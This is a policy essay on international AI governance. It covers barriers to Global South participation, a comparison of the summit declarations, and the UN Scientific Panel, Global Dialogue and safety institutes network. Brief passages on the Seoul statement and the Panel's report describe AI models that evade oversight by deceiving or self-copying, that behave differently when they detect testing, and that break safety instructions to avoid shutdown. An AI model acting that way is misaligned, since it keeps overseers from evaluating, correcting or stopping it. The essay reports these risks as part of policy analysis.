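There seem to be no public figures on visa refusals for the AI talks, but visa problems have kept people out of similar meetings. When Costa Rica hosted RightsCon, a large conference on human rights and technology, in 2023, it refused visas to as many as 300 people from Global Majority countries, according to Tech Policy Press' *RightsCon canceled after Zambia requires full alignment with national values*. Legalbrief's *African countries face visa obstacles* (2026) reports that visa obstacles also led Sudan, Yemen, Sierra Leone, Senegal and The Gambia to send smaller official delegations to UN climate talks in Bonn in June 2026.

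People who have funding can still be refused visas. Joseph Robert Linda, a Ugandan health advocate, raised about $4,000 from sponsors to attend a conference in Munich, but Germany refused him a visa because it doubted his documents and his intention to leave. TimesLIVE's *Tighter borders bar African activists from summits on poor nations* (2025) adds that he learned of the decision three or four days before the conference.

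Expertise doesn't always help people get visas. Visa officers rejected applications from two members of the Bangladesh Midwifery Society who wanted to attend a congress in Lisbon, though the society had persuaded its government to hire 5,000 more midwives (Citizen Digital's *African, Asian experts denied EU visas for major midwives summit*).

These cases matter for AI because Geneva hosted the Global Dialogue and will host the next AI summit, and Switzerland belongs to the same visa area as Germany and Portugal. Registration for the Dialogue closed on 25 June, according to CADE's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Someone who registered that day had 11 days to get a visa, but consulates in this area normally allow up to 15 days to process an application.

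The next Dialogue is in New York. A 1947 treaty obliges the United States to admit people on UN business, but in 2025 the US refused visas to Palestinian officials ahead of the General Assembly.

A summit's dates can also exclude people. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, pointed out that the New Delhi summit coincided with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Hosts can avoid such conflicts at no cost by checking for major holidays before they set the dates.

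Language is a hard barrier to remove. Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* describes a meeting where Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who co-chaired the first Dialogue, acknowledged that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups were missing, partly because of language barriers. The UN normally interprets its meetings into six languages, which does little for someone who speaks Guaraní or Hausa. Delegates also do much of their work in corridor conversations and early drafts, often in English and without interpretation.

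### Too many meetings for a small team

The Dialogue had 12 official sessions and 59 side events in two days, with up to two thematic discussions at once. A delegation of two could cover both discussions but would have nobody left for side events or private meetings with other governments.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union's *Geneva AI Governance Week* lists three major AI events in the same convention centre that week, one of which began on the Dialogue's second day. WAICO's signing ceremony took place in Shanghai the following week.

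A large foreign ministry can send different specialists to each event, but in a small one, the official who speaks on AI safety may also draft the data protection law and be responsible for the country's broadband. Participants at the meeting that Global Network Initiative described proposed a "model law" for countries that lack people to draft their own. This suggests that the shortage continues after delegates get home, when a government may have good principles but nobody to turn them into rules.

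### An estimate of what four trips cost

Suppose a small African ministry sends two officials to four meetings in one year, one each in New Delhi, Geneva, Shanghai and New York. The fares and nightly allowances below are assumed round numbers, not quoted prices or official UN rates.

| City | Return fare | Nights and allowance | Visa, insurance and local transport | Cost for two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
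| New Delhi | $1,100 | 6 at $250 | $200 | $5,600 |
| Geneva | $1,200 | 6 at $400 | $200 | $7,600 |
| Shanghai | $1,400 | 5 at $250 | $200 | $5,700 |
| New York | $1,500 | 6 at $450 | $200 | $8,800 |
| **Total** | | | | **$27,700** |

The Geneva trip comes to $3,800 per person, close to the $4,000 that Linda raised for Munich. If every price were a third lower or higher, the total would be roughly $18,000 or $37,000.

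Staff time may be the larger burden. If each official spends five working days preparing for a trip, six travelling and attending, and two reporting back, the four trips take 104 staff days, almost half a working year for one person. At an annual salary of $12,000, that time comes to only about $5,700 in pay, but the ministry can't replace the lost work for that amount if nobody else in the office knows the subject.

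Travel for all 118 countries that the UN's Advisory Body found outside the talks in 2024 would cost about $3.3 million a year, which is cheap by international standards.

Many governments could also avoid much of this cost by relying on diplomats already in place. They take part in the Global Dialogue through their UN missions, and most have diplomats in New York and Geneva. They would then pay only to attend in New Delhi and Shanghai, at $11,300. But a diplomat who also covers trade and health may be able to do little more than read out a statement, so this would not solve the shortage of experts.

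### What a travel grant cannot buy

Even if a donor paid the full cost of sending two officials to a summit, the host would already have chosen the themes. Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, note that the summit series has no central secretariat, no transparent way of choosing hosts and no multi-year agenda. Each host can start again with its own priorities, as India did.

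The arrangement also leaves outsiders little time. Switzerland was confirmed as the next host only during the New Delhi summit. By 13 April, less than two months later, the organisers of a consultation on the Geneva summit had sent their findings to the Swiss government. They had received 55 written submissions, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. The UN's consultation before the Global Dialogue stayed open until the end of April and drew 1,532 submissions.

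The UN gives governments a fairer chance to set the agenda, because the General Assembly chose the Dialogue's seven themes in a resolution adopted by consensus. The UN also shared its *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* with a regional meeting for Africa. Participants could influence the subtopics and how the themes were grouped, but by then they could not reopen the seven themes.

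Competition for the more influential roles was stiff. In May 2026 the co-chairs asked for volunteers to help lead the thematic discussions, and almost 200 people and organisations sent 366 expressions of interest, according to the United Nations' *Co-chairs' letter* (2026). The final programme had eight places for cluster co-chairs, four for governments and four for others, as well as some facilitators. Most volunteers could not have a role, even with a travel grant, because there were too few places.

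Civil society groups have the most direct complaints about drafting. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for TEDIC, a digital rights group in Paraguay, Sequera Buzarquis reports that civil society organisations were shut out of the negotiations at both the Paris and New Delhi summits. The draft New Delhi text sent to Council of the EU members was marked for a restricted group of recipients, so a group like TEDIC could not simply read it and comment.

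This alone does not show discrimination against the Global South, because governments usually negotiate declarations among themselves and a French or American campaign group would have had no automatic right to join either. The stronger complaint is that nothing connected the public sessions to the closed ones. Paris had a steering committee and working groups with outside members, and India accredited civil society events and put some on the main programme, but Hickok and colleagues found that these discussions had little influence on decisions. They call this a "participation paradox", similar to the pattern Png described in 2022. The final New Delhi text doesn't mention rights, which fits that account.

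Mago and Tewari, in *Insights Document*, report the same problem from meetings held on four continents before the summit. Civil society and academic groups from the Global South were still only consulted, and had limited influence over the rules. These accounts call for some caution because most come from organisations that want a larger role for themselves, but the access rules they describe are easy to check.

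The Global Dialogue has no negotiated declaration, so nobody can be excluded from drafting one. Its two co-chairs wrote an 18-page summary, which the Center on International Cooperation says they released on 8 September. Five civil society coalitions had sent them requests in July through Global Network Initiative. The summary's four areas of convergence include human rights and capacity-building, which the coalitions wanted, but not the red lines or the "precautionary approach" they also requested. The co-chairs may have correctly judged that governments did not agree on those two points, but participants can't easily tell. A Global Network Initiative report on the Geneva meetings says the process lacks transparency about how people's input affects the outcome.

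Countries that attend the meetings face other barriers. A country could help write a rule on training frontier models, but the rule would still depend on the few states that own most of the compute. A small state also has little means of holding others to their promises after a summit, because the summit series has no system for tracking commitments from one host to the next.

### Who pays the speakers

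Groups that can't pay for their own travel depend on donors. The UN's travel support for the first Dialogue came from the ASEAN Foundation, Slovakia's foreign ministry and two German political foundations, the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung and the Heinrich Böll Foundation. The Dialogue's secretariat chose the recipients after a global call, so the donors had less control than if they had chosen the recipients themselves. The UN publishes the donors' names but not the number of people they helped.

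Donors can also withdraw their funding. Tech Policy Press reports that some organisations due to attend RightsCon in 2026 had lost money when the Trump administration dismantled the American aid agency USAID and cancelled State Department programmes on internet freedom. A change of government in Washington can therefore determine whether a group in Nairobi can afford to speak at a meeting in Geneva. Sequera Buzarquis wants public or multilateral funds to pay for independent participation, which would at least spread that risk across several governments.

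The AI Now Institute (2026), an American research group critical of the AI industry, questions whether civil society should attend the summits. It argues that organisers are opaque and often treat participation as a formality, while campaigns against AI companies have more effect nationally or in towns where companies plan data centres. The argument has some force for a group with three employees, which could spend those 104 staff days on a bill in its own parliament. It is weaker for groups in countries with little control over the companies whose products they use, because these groups may win a good national law and still need other governments to act.

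### Governments that keep critics out

RightsCon was supposed to open in Lusaka, Zambia, in May 2026. The organiser, Access Now, expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online, from over 150 countries. It had chosen Zambia partly to keep a promise to bring the conference back to Africa, where more Africans could attend.

Zambia's government endorsed RightsCon in a press release on 26 April. According to Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026), the technology ministry called the next day to say that Chinese diplomats objected to participants from Taiwan. On 28 April state media announced that the government had "postponed" the conference. Access Now says it then heard informally that RightsCon could go ahead if it moderated certain topics and excluded groups at risk, including the Taiwanese participants, even online, but Access Now refused.

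In its letter, the ministry instead said it wanted more information about the topics to ensure "full alignment with Zambia's national values". Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026) quotes an activist on the local organising committee who also blamed Chinese pressure over Taiwan. The two accounts of Chinese pressure may come from the same officials, so they may not be fully independent, but the timing makes it hard to believe that the ministry had only just learned what the conference was about.

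Zambia signed the WAICO agreement eleven weeks later. Its government gained a place in an international AI body in the same year that it stopped critics from around the world, including its own citizens, from meeting in its capital. Zambia's membership therefore doesn't show that those critics were heard. Meanwhile, the Law Association of Zambia was asking the High Court to strike down parts of the Cyber Crimes Act, in a dispute much like the one over Kenya's digital identity system.

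India's restrictions were much milder. It kept civil society out of the New Delhi summit on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke and heads of state attended. Security could explain some of this, since hosts often limit access when leaders gather. But technology executives were allowed in that day, so companies had access to the leaders that their critics did not have.

Alanoca and Okolo write that in 2025 AI for Good, the annual summit of the UN's telecommunications agency, censored the researcher Abeba Birhane's remarks about AI's effects on society. Almost half the speakers that year came from technology companies.

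Holding events online would help people who can't get visas, but the conditions reported in Zambia also applied to online participants. Sequera Buzarquis proposes confidential channels for groups whose governments restrict them. Organisers would have to check who was using these channels without publishing names, which is awkward when the process is also meant to be transparent.

### Remedies and their record

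Travel funding has helped people get heard, but its results have been limited. Global Network Initiative and an Indian university centre brought close to 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to New Delhi, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections and Recommendations*. Their events brought together more than 400 people, but there is no sign that the funding changed the declaration. Visa help, which the five coalitions requested for the next Dialogue, might do more per dollar, because a visa refusal wastes whatever a sponsor has already spent.

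López thought the regional dialogues before Geneva were especially effective at reaching people whom language had kept out. She helped run the process, but her view is plausible because regional meetings are cheaper to travel to and more likely to use a language participants speak. The coalitions want the regional and online consultations to continue. Sequera Buzarquis also asks for regional meetings in local languages that can add items to the agenda.

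Shared delegations have worked in climate talks. The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of 39 countries, pools its negotiators and helped to get the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement. African or Caribbean governments could divide the work on AI in the same way, with one country following safety testing and another following compute. But countries agree on a shared position more easily when they face the same threat. Kenya has signed a call for tighter control of frontier models, while Nigeria dismisses much of the worry, so an African delegation might have to stay silent on such controls.

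The largest proposal is the UN's Global Fund on AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. In New Delhi, Secretary-General António Guterres set a target of $3 billion (United Nations). In July he was still pressing governments to create the fund, so it has no results to assess. All the UN financing options in his earlier report to the General Assembly were voluntary.

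Divided evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, $3 billion would give each about $22 million. That would buy about 560 advanced chips at an assumed $40,000 each, while the United States has allowed Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy up to 35,000. It could instead pay a team of specialists for many years. The UN Scientific Panel's latest brief supports spending the money on specialists. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, compute and training numbers "tell only part of the story", and countries also need expertise and relevant data.

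Several other remedies cost almost nothing but require hosts to give up some control. A host could publish draft declarations, explain which comments it rejected and report on the previous summit's promises. The coalitions also asked the UN to give speakers at least two weeks' notice of changes to panels, and to give people a way to contribute if they can't attend or don't get a chance to speak.

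The New York session is the UN's next chance to adopt such changes. On 16 October 2026, the UN named the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state of roughly 47,000 people, as the session's co-chairs. If they do as their predecessors did, they will help decide what governments discuss and then write the summary, which is more influence than most countries get by sending a delegation.

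## What wide and narrow forums have produced

Bringing in more countries might weaken the talks' statements on safety, even if hosts solved the visa problems and published their drafts. The AI summits seem to support this worry. At Bletchley in 2023, 28 countries warned of catastrophic harm, while the declaration that 90 countries endorsed in New Delhi in 2026 doesn't contain the word "risk". But each summit had a different host, and American policy changed halfway through the series, so the number of countries may not be the cause.

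### Four summit texts compared

| | Bletchley (November 2023) | Seoul (May 2024) | Paris (February 2025) | New Delhi (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that signed, besides the EU | 28 | 10 at leaders' level, 27 at ministers' level | 57 | 90 |
| African countries among them | 3 | 3, all at ministers' level | 7 | 12 |
| United States, China and India | All three | The United States at both levels, India at ministers' level | China and India | All three |
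| Catastrophic risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Severe risks from weapons and loss of oversight | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Promises by companies | None in the text | Safety frameworks with risk thresholds | No new ones in the text | Usage data and tests in more languages |
| Follow-up | Another summit and a research network | Proposals on thresholds before Paris | Work on energy, jobs and public-interest AI | Voluntary projects and company reports |

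The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) expresses special concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about models that don't follow human intent. It sets no tests or limits. Its firmest promises are to meet again in 2024 and to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier safety.

Six months later, ministers in Seoul were more precise. They said in a statement, included in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024), that a model could pose a severe risk if it meaningfully helped non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. So could a model able to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would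 be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed that statement. The summit text with the most detail on catastrophic risk therefore had nearly as many signatories as the Bletchley Declaration, including a similar number from the Global South. China did not sign, although it had accepted the word "catastrophic" at Bletchley.

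The Paris AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains no thresholds. It praises the earlier summits and "notes" the voluntary commitments made there. The summit's more concrete results were an observatory on AI's energy use and a platform for public-interest AI, whose nine founding countries include Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. Krishnamurthy, in *AI Action Summit*, reports that the summit sidelined discussion of AI risks.

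### Whether new members weakened the texts

Most of the growth between Bletchley and Paris came from Europe. Of the 57 countries on the Paris list, 22 had signed at Bletchley and 35 had not. But 21 of those 35 belong to the European Union, which had signed the Bletchley text itself. That leaves 14, including Norway, Monaco and the Vatican as well as Senegal, South Africa and Thailand. It would be surprising if those 14 had talked the other 43 out of mentioning catastrophe. (The list names Estonia twice. Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) counts 61 countries, which would not change the argument much.)

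The change of host is a more likely cause. Britain called its meeting a safety summit, while France called its own an action summit and used it to attract investment. India co-chaired the Paris meeting, so a government from the Global South helped set the new direction. But India had signed the much stricter Seoul statement only nine months earlier, which suggests it could accept strong safety language when the host wanted it.

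American policy changed at almost the same time. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The two best-known refusals to sign the summit's text came from the United States and Britain, but Britain's government complained that the text did too little on national security.

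The United States returned as an endorser in New Delhi. *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) lists it among the first endorsers, along with China, the EU and the UK. A host that wants American support has to write something the American government can accept, whether the forum is large or small.

Four summits are too few to separate these causes with any confidence, because the host changed every time and the membership grew while American policy shifted. Other texts from 2026 also suggest that a group's size is a poor guide to what it will agree to. The nine governments behind November's Paris declaration set no shared limits on risk. Leaders from 20 countries, including Kenya and South Africa, supported the Finnish-Norwegian call, which asked for mandatory testing.

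### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and the total later rose to 20. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit and to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. Three Chinese developers eventually signed, although China's government had not endorsed the texts that other governments agreed to in Seoul.

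By the end of 2025, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework, none of them Chinese. That is a decent record for a voluntary promise, though Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs before Seoul. Publishing a framework was also the easy part of the promise. The United Nations panel notes that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their thresholds, but that the companies define these thresholds themselves and nobody outside the companies verifies them.

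The two promises companies made in New Delhi, on usage data and languages, are less demanding. The South Centre brief says companies should report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process. That framework is also voluntary, so companies that do nothing to keep the promises don't have to report.

### How the UN chose its Scientific Panel

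UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the Panel's 40 members after an open call and an independent review. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The members come from 37 countries, with eight from Africa and four from Latin America and the Caribbean. All 40 serve for three years in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

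The General Assembly created the Panel by consensus in August 2025, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments to it. The US representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The objection was partly about rivalry, as the representative also said AI technologies would determine economic and strategic competition this century.

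The list received 117 votes, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The Republic reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian member, citing the member's close links with Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank. Another 72 UN members recorded no vote, so the list did not quite have worldwide support.

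The supporters wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

### What the Panel found in July 2026

The Panel wrote its preliminary report in about three months. Much of it concerns the danger that governments cannot tell how capable or safe a model is. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

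The report warns that the gap between AI's abilities and people's methods of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and cites laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The Panel, which has members from Burkina Faso, Pakistan and Uganda, said more about loss of control than the governments did in Paris or New Delhi.

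Wider membership also did not stop the report from covering present harms. The report gives an example from Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation has turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides" in a sentence telling patients what they had received intravenously. On jobs, it cites evidence that employment of young American workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by roughly 15% relative to others, but also Danish data that show almost no effect.

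The Panel calls the main difficulty for governments an "evidence dilemma". If they act now, they may choose the wrong rule, but if they wait for firm evidence, it may be too late. The Panel can't recommend a rule, because its mandate lets it inform policy but not prescribe it. The mandate also excludes military uses of AI, some of which are among the most dangerous.

### The dispute over the Panel's independence

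Governments disagreed from the start about how independent the UN's AI panel should be. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that developing countries wanted governments to have some administrative influence and more say in nominations. Richer countries firmly opposed this.

Nearly everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for such companies in the United States. These four may know more about frontier models than most academics, so excluding them could deprive the Panel of useful expertise. But readers need to know which parts of the report these members worked on, and whether they stepped aside on subjects that affect their employers.

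Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, make the most detailed criticism. The report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions. It includes no declarations of the members' interests. It also criticises tests designed by developers while relying heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this proves that anyone has captured the Panel. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.)

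They also ask why the report gives so much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk. They think this focus matches the research interests of some prominent Panel members, and that the Panel should explain how it chose its priorities. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) instead criticizes the report for obscuring the people behind AI's harms.

The request for an explanation is reasonable, but the emphasis on catastrophe is not by itself a sign of bias, since the Panel may have judged that those risks deserved the space. Readers can't check this because the report presents a "broad consensus" and does not show where its members disagreed. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that a separate advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. This would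 partly solve the problem by making objections visible without letting objectors rewrite the findings.

The Panel is also not fully independent of the UN. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, and preferred to draw on several UN agencies. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, although staff from other agencies helped. The people who supported drafting reported to the Panel on the substance, which gives its independence some protection.

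The AI Panel is usually compared with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose member governments approve each summary for policymakers line by line and whose full cycle takes six or seven years. The AI Panel is faster because it has no such procedure, but governments can more easily ignore a report they did not approve. Speed seems to matter more than approval here because AI changes so quickly. The Panel could fix the gaps in disclosure without slowing down much.

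### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

On 6 and 7 July 2026, the Panel presented its report to the first Global Dialogue. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the co-chairs gave a lower figure of 2,200 participants soon afterwards. More governments took part than endorsed any summit declaration.

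Rein Tammsaar, one of the co-chairs, had hoped for "AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. The outcome was much smaller. The co-chairs' summary listed only broad areas of agreement, and participants did not have to commit to anything. UN ODET says the co-chairs see the UN as a "distinctive convening platform" for this work.

In an essay for the Global Network Initiative, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, credit the Dialogue with bringing civil society's long-standing concerns into a high-level meeting. But they think it treated more access to AI as plainly desirable and rarely identified the companies or governments responsible for harm. They want it to separate questions that need more discussion from harms that researchers have already documented, and to set expectations about those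 harms, including mandatory disclosure by companies.

The General Assembly gave the Dialogue no power to impose such duties, so meeting that demand would require a new mandate. The Dialogue could still publish a list of documented harms and ask each government what it has done about them. That would be more useful than another general statement, and it would be easy to see which governments had not answered.

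The experts whose discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise were somewhat more positive. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. They also credited the Panel's report with extending the UN's attention from capacity-building to safety and security. Others found the discussion abstract and doubted that it had a clear path forward.

The next session of the Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, with the Panel's first full report as evidence. It is the last session under the present mandate, which governments will have to extend if they want to use the Dialogue to keep track of what they promised.

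### The network of safety institutes

The network began in Seoul, where ten countries and the EU signed a statement of intent. All ten had signed the Bletchley declaration, but the other 18 countries that signed it were not founding members, so the network was much narrower than the "inclusive" research network the declaration had promised. Kenya later became the only African member. Germany and Italy signed in Seoul but are not separate members today.

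India signed the Seoul ministers' statement, which planned cooperation between safety institutes, but not the leaders' statement that led to the network. China signed neither. Both now have institutes or associations that could take part, but neither does. Network members can still test Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, but only after release. They also miss what Indian testers might find, such as the caste bias that experts found in the Singapore exercise.

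The network's joint tests in ten languages are among the most concrete results of any forum here. They produced methods, data and findings that other researchers can criticise. But the tests used models that were already public. The most sensitive work happens between one government and one company. The American institute, for example, has separate agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The network itself has no power to make a company hand over a model or delay its release.

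The British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names in 2025, and the network did the same that December. The network still had only ten members, so the change was not caused by an influx of members from the Global South. It is therefore a useful check on the summit comparison, because here a small group moved away from the language of safety when its most powerful members did.

### The International AI Safety Report

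Governments at Bletchley also backed an expert review of the science of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim version came out before the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. About 100 experts worked on each full edition.

More than 30 governments and international organisations, including China and India, have nominated members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. The nominees comment on drafts, but the writers control the content. The United States backed the 2025 edition but declined to back the 2026 edition. Neither nominating a panel member nor backing the report obliges a government to act on the findings.

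The report covers a narrower subject than the UN Panel's, concentrating on general-purpose AI and its risks, but its membership is not very narrow. The British government hosts its secretariat, which raises funding concerns similar to those critics have about the UN Panel's donors.

The two reports' similar conclusions shouldn't count as two separate confirmations, because the reports are not fully independent. Bengio has a leading role in both, and the UN Panel cites the Safety Report for some of its main points, including the evidence dilemma and the dependence on developers' goodwill. Their agreement is still useful to governments that trust only one of them.

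### The forums on four measures

The table compares the forums by what they cover and what they have delivered. The two scientific bodies do not make rules, so the relevant commitment for them is to publish an assessment.

| Forum | Coverage of frontier developers | Coverage of affected countries | Specific commitments | Evidence of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley and Seoul summits | Strong: both leading governments at Bletchley, and American and Chinese companies in Seoul | Limited | Company frameworks and proposals on thresholds | Partial: twelve of 20 companies published frameworks, but the Paris text had no thresholds |
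| Paris and New Delhi summits | Uneven: the United States did not sign in Paris | Wide, though most African countries signed neither text | Mostly voluntary projects | Little, with no shared record of progress |
| UN Scientific Panel | Indirect, through published research and a few company employees | Wide: experts from 37 countries | Annual reports | Published its preliminary report on time |
| Global Dialogue | Present, but under no duties | Widest: 163 delegations | None | Nothing to check |
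| Network of safety institutes | Good for American companies through members' own agreements, weak for Chinese ones | Narrow: Kenya is the only African member | Joint tests | Published methods and results |
| International AI Safety Report | Indirect, through published research | Fairly wide: nominees from about 30 countries | Regular reports | Published an interim report and two full editions |

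The narrow network has the best record of technical work, mostly because its members have laboratories and staff. Limiting a forum to fewer countries would not create these resources. The UN bodies cover far more countries but lack access to companies' internal information, and adding or removing members would not give them that access.

### Linking UN science with testing by a smaller group

The UN Panel describes the existing forums, including the institutes' network, as "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It suggests the UN as one possible host for a continuing discussion between developers, governments and scientists. One speaker in Tanner and colleagues' discussion had a more modest role in mind for the UN, coordinating existing bodies as a conductor does an orchestra.

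A division of labour could work roughly like this:

1. The Panel identifies a question that published research can't answer, such as how much AI helps a novice make a biological weapon.
2. A few institutes with secure facilities and access to frontier models run the tests.
3. They publish the method and the general result, and give dangerous details only to governments and evaluators who need them.
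4. The Panel weighs the result in its next report, and the Global Dialogue discusses what to do about it.

Influenza research already works in a similar way. Laboratories in more than 120 countries collect samples and send them to a handful of specialised centres. The World Health Organization uses their analysis to recommend vaccines twice a year. Few countries could run such a centre, but many contribute samples and can use the results.

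In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples with the influenza system because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Four years later governments agreed on a framework that tied sharing samples more closely to sharing benefits. A similar system for AI could fail for the same reason if Kenya or India supplied languages and reports of harm but never learned how the models performed, or got no help with fixing them.

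Secrecy is a harder problem for AI. Most governments would have to trust tests they could not see or repeat, run by institutes from countries whose companies profit from the models. Regional institutes could help by running the less sensitive tests themselves, especially in local languages. The Panel notes that building such institutes and lending technical staff to regulators may help countries gain the capacity they lack. An observer from outside the network could also watch a sensitive test without taking away the dangerous details.

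The United States would probably oppose giving the UN authority over its testing centre. But the weakest form of the link doesn't require that authority, because the Panel can already read and cite whatever the institutes publish. The Panel still lacks a way to request a test and get a public answer, even if the answer is no.

China's absence from the network matters more as the network's link to the UN becomes stronger. If the network became the UN's unofficial testing arm, China could reasonably object that a small group was testing everyone's models. China's own association of laboratories could run the same tests in parallel and publish its results. The Panel could then compare both sets of results without asking either side to hand over an unreleased model.
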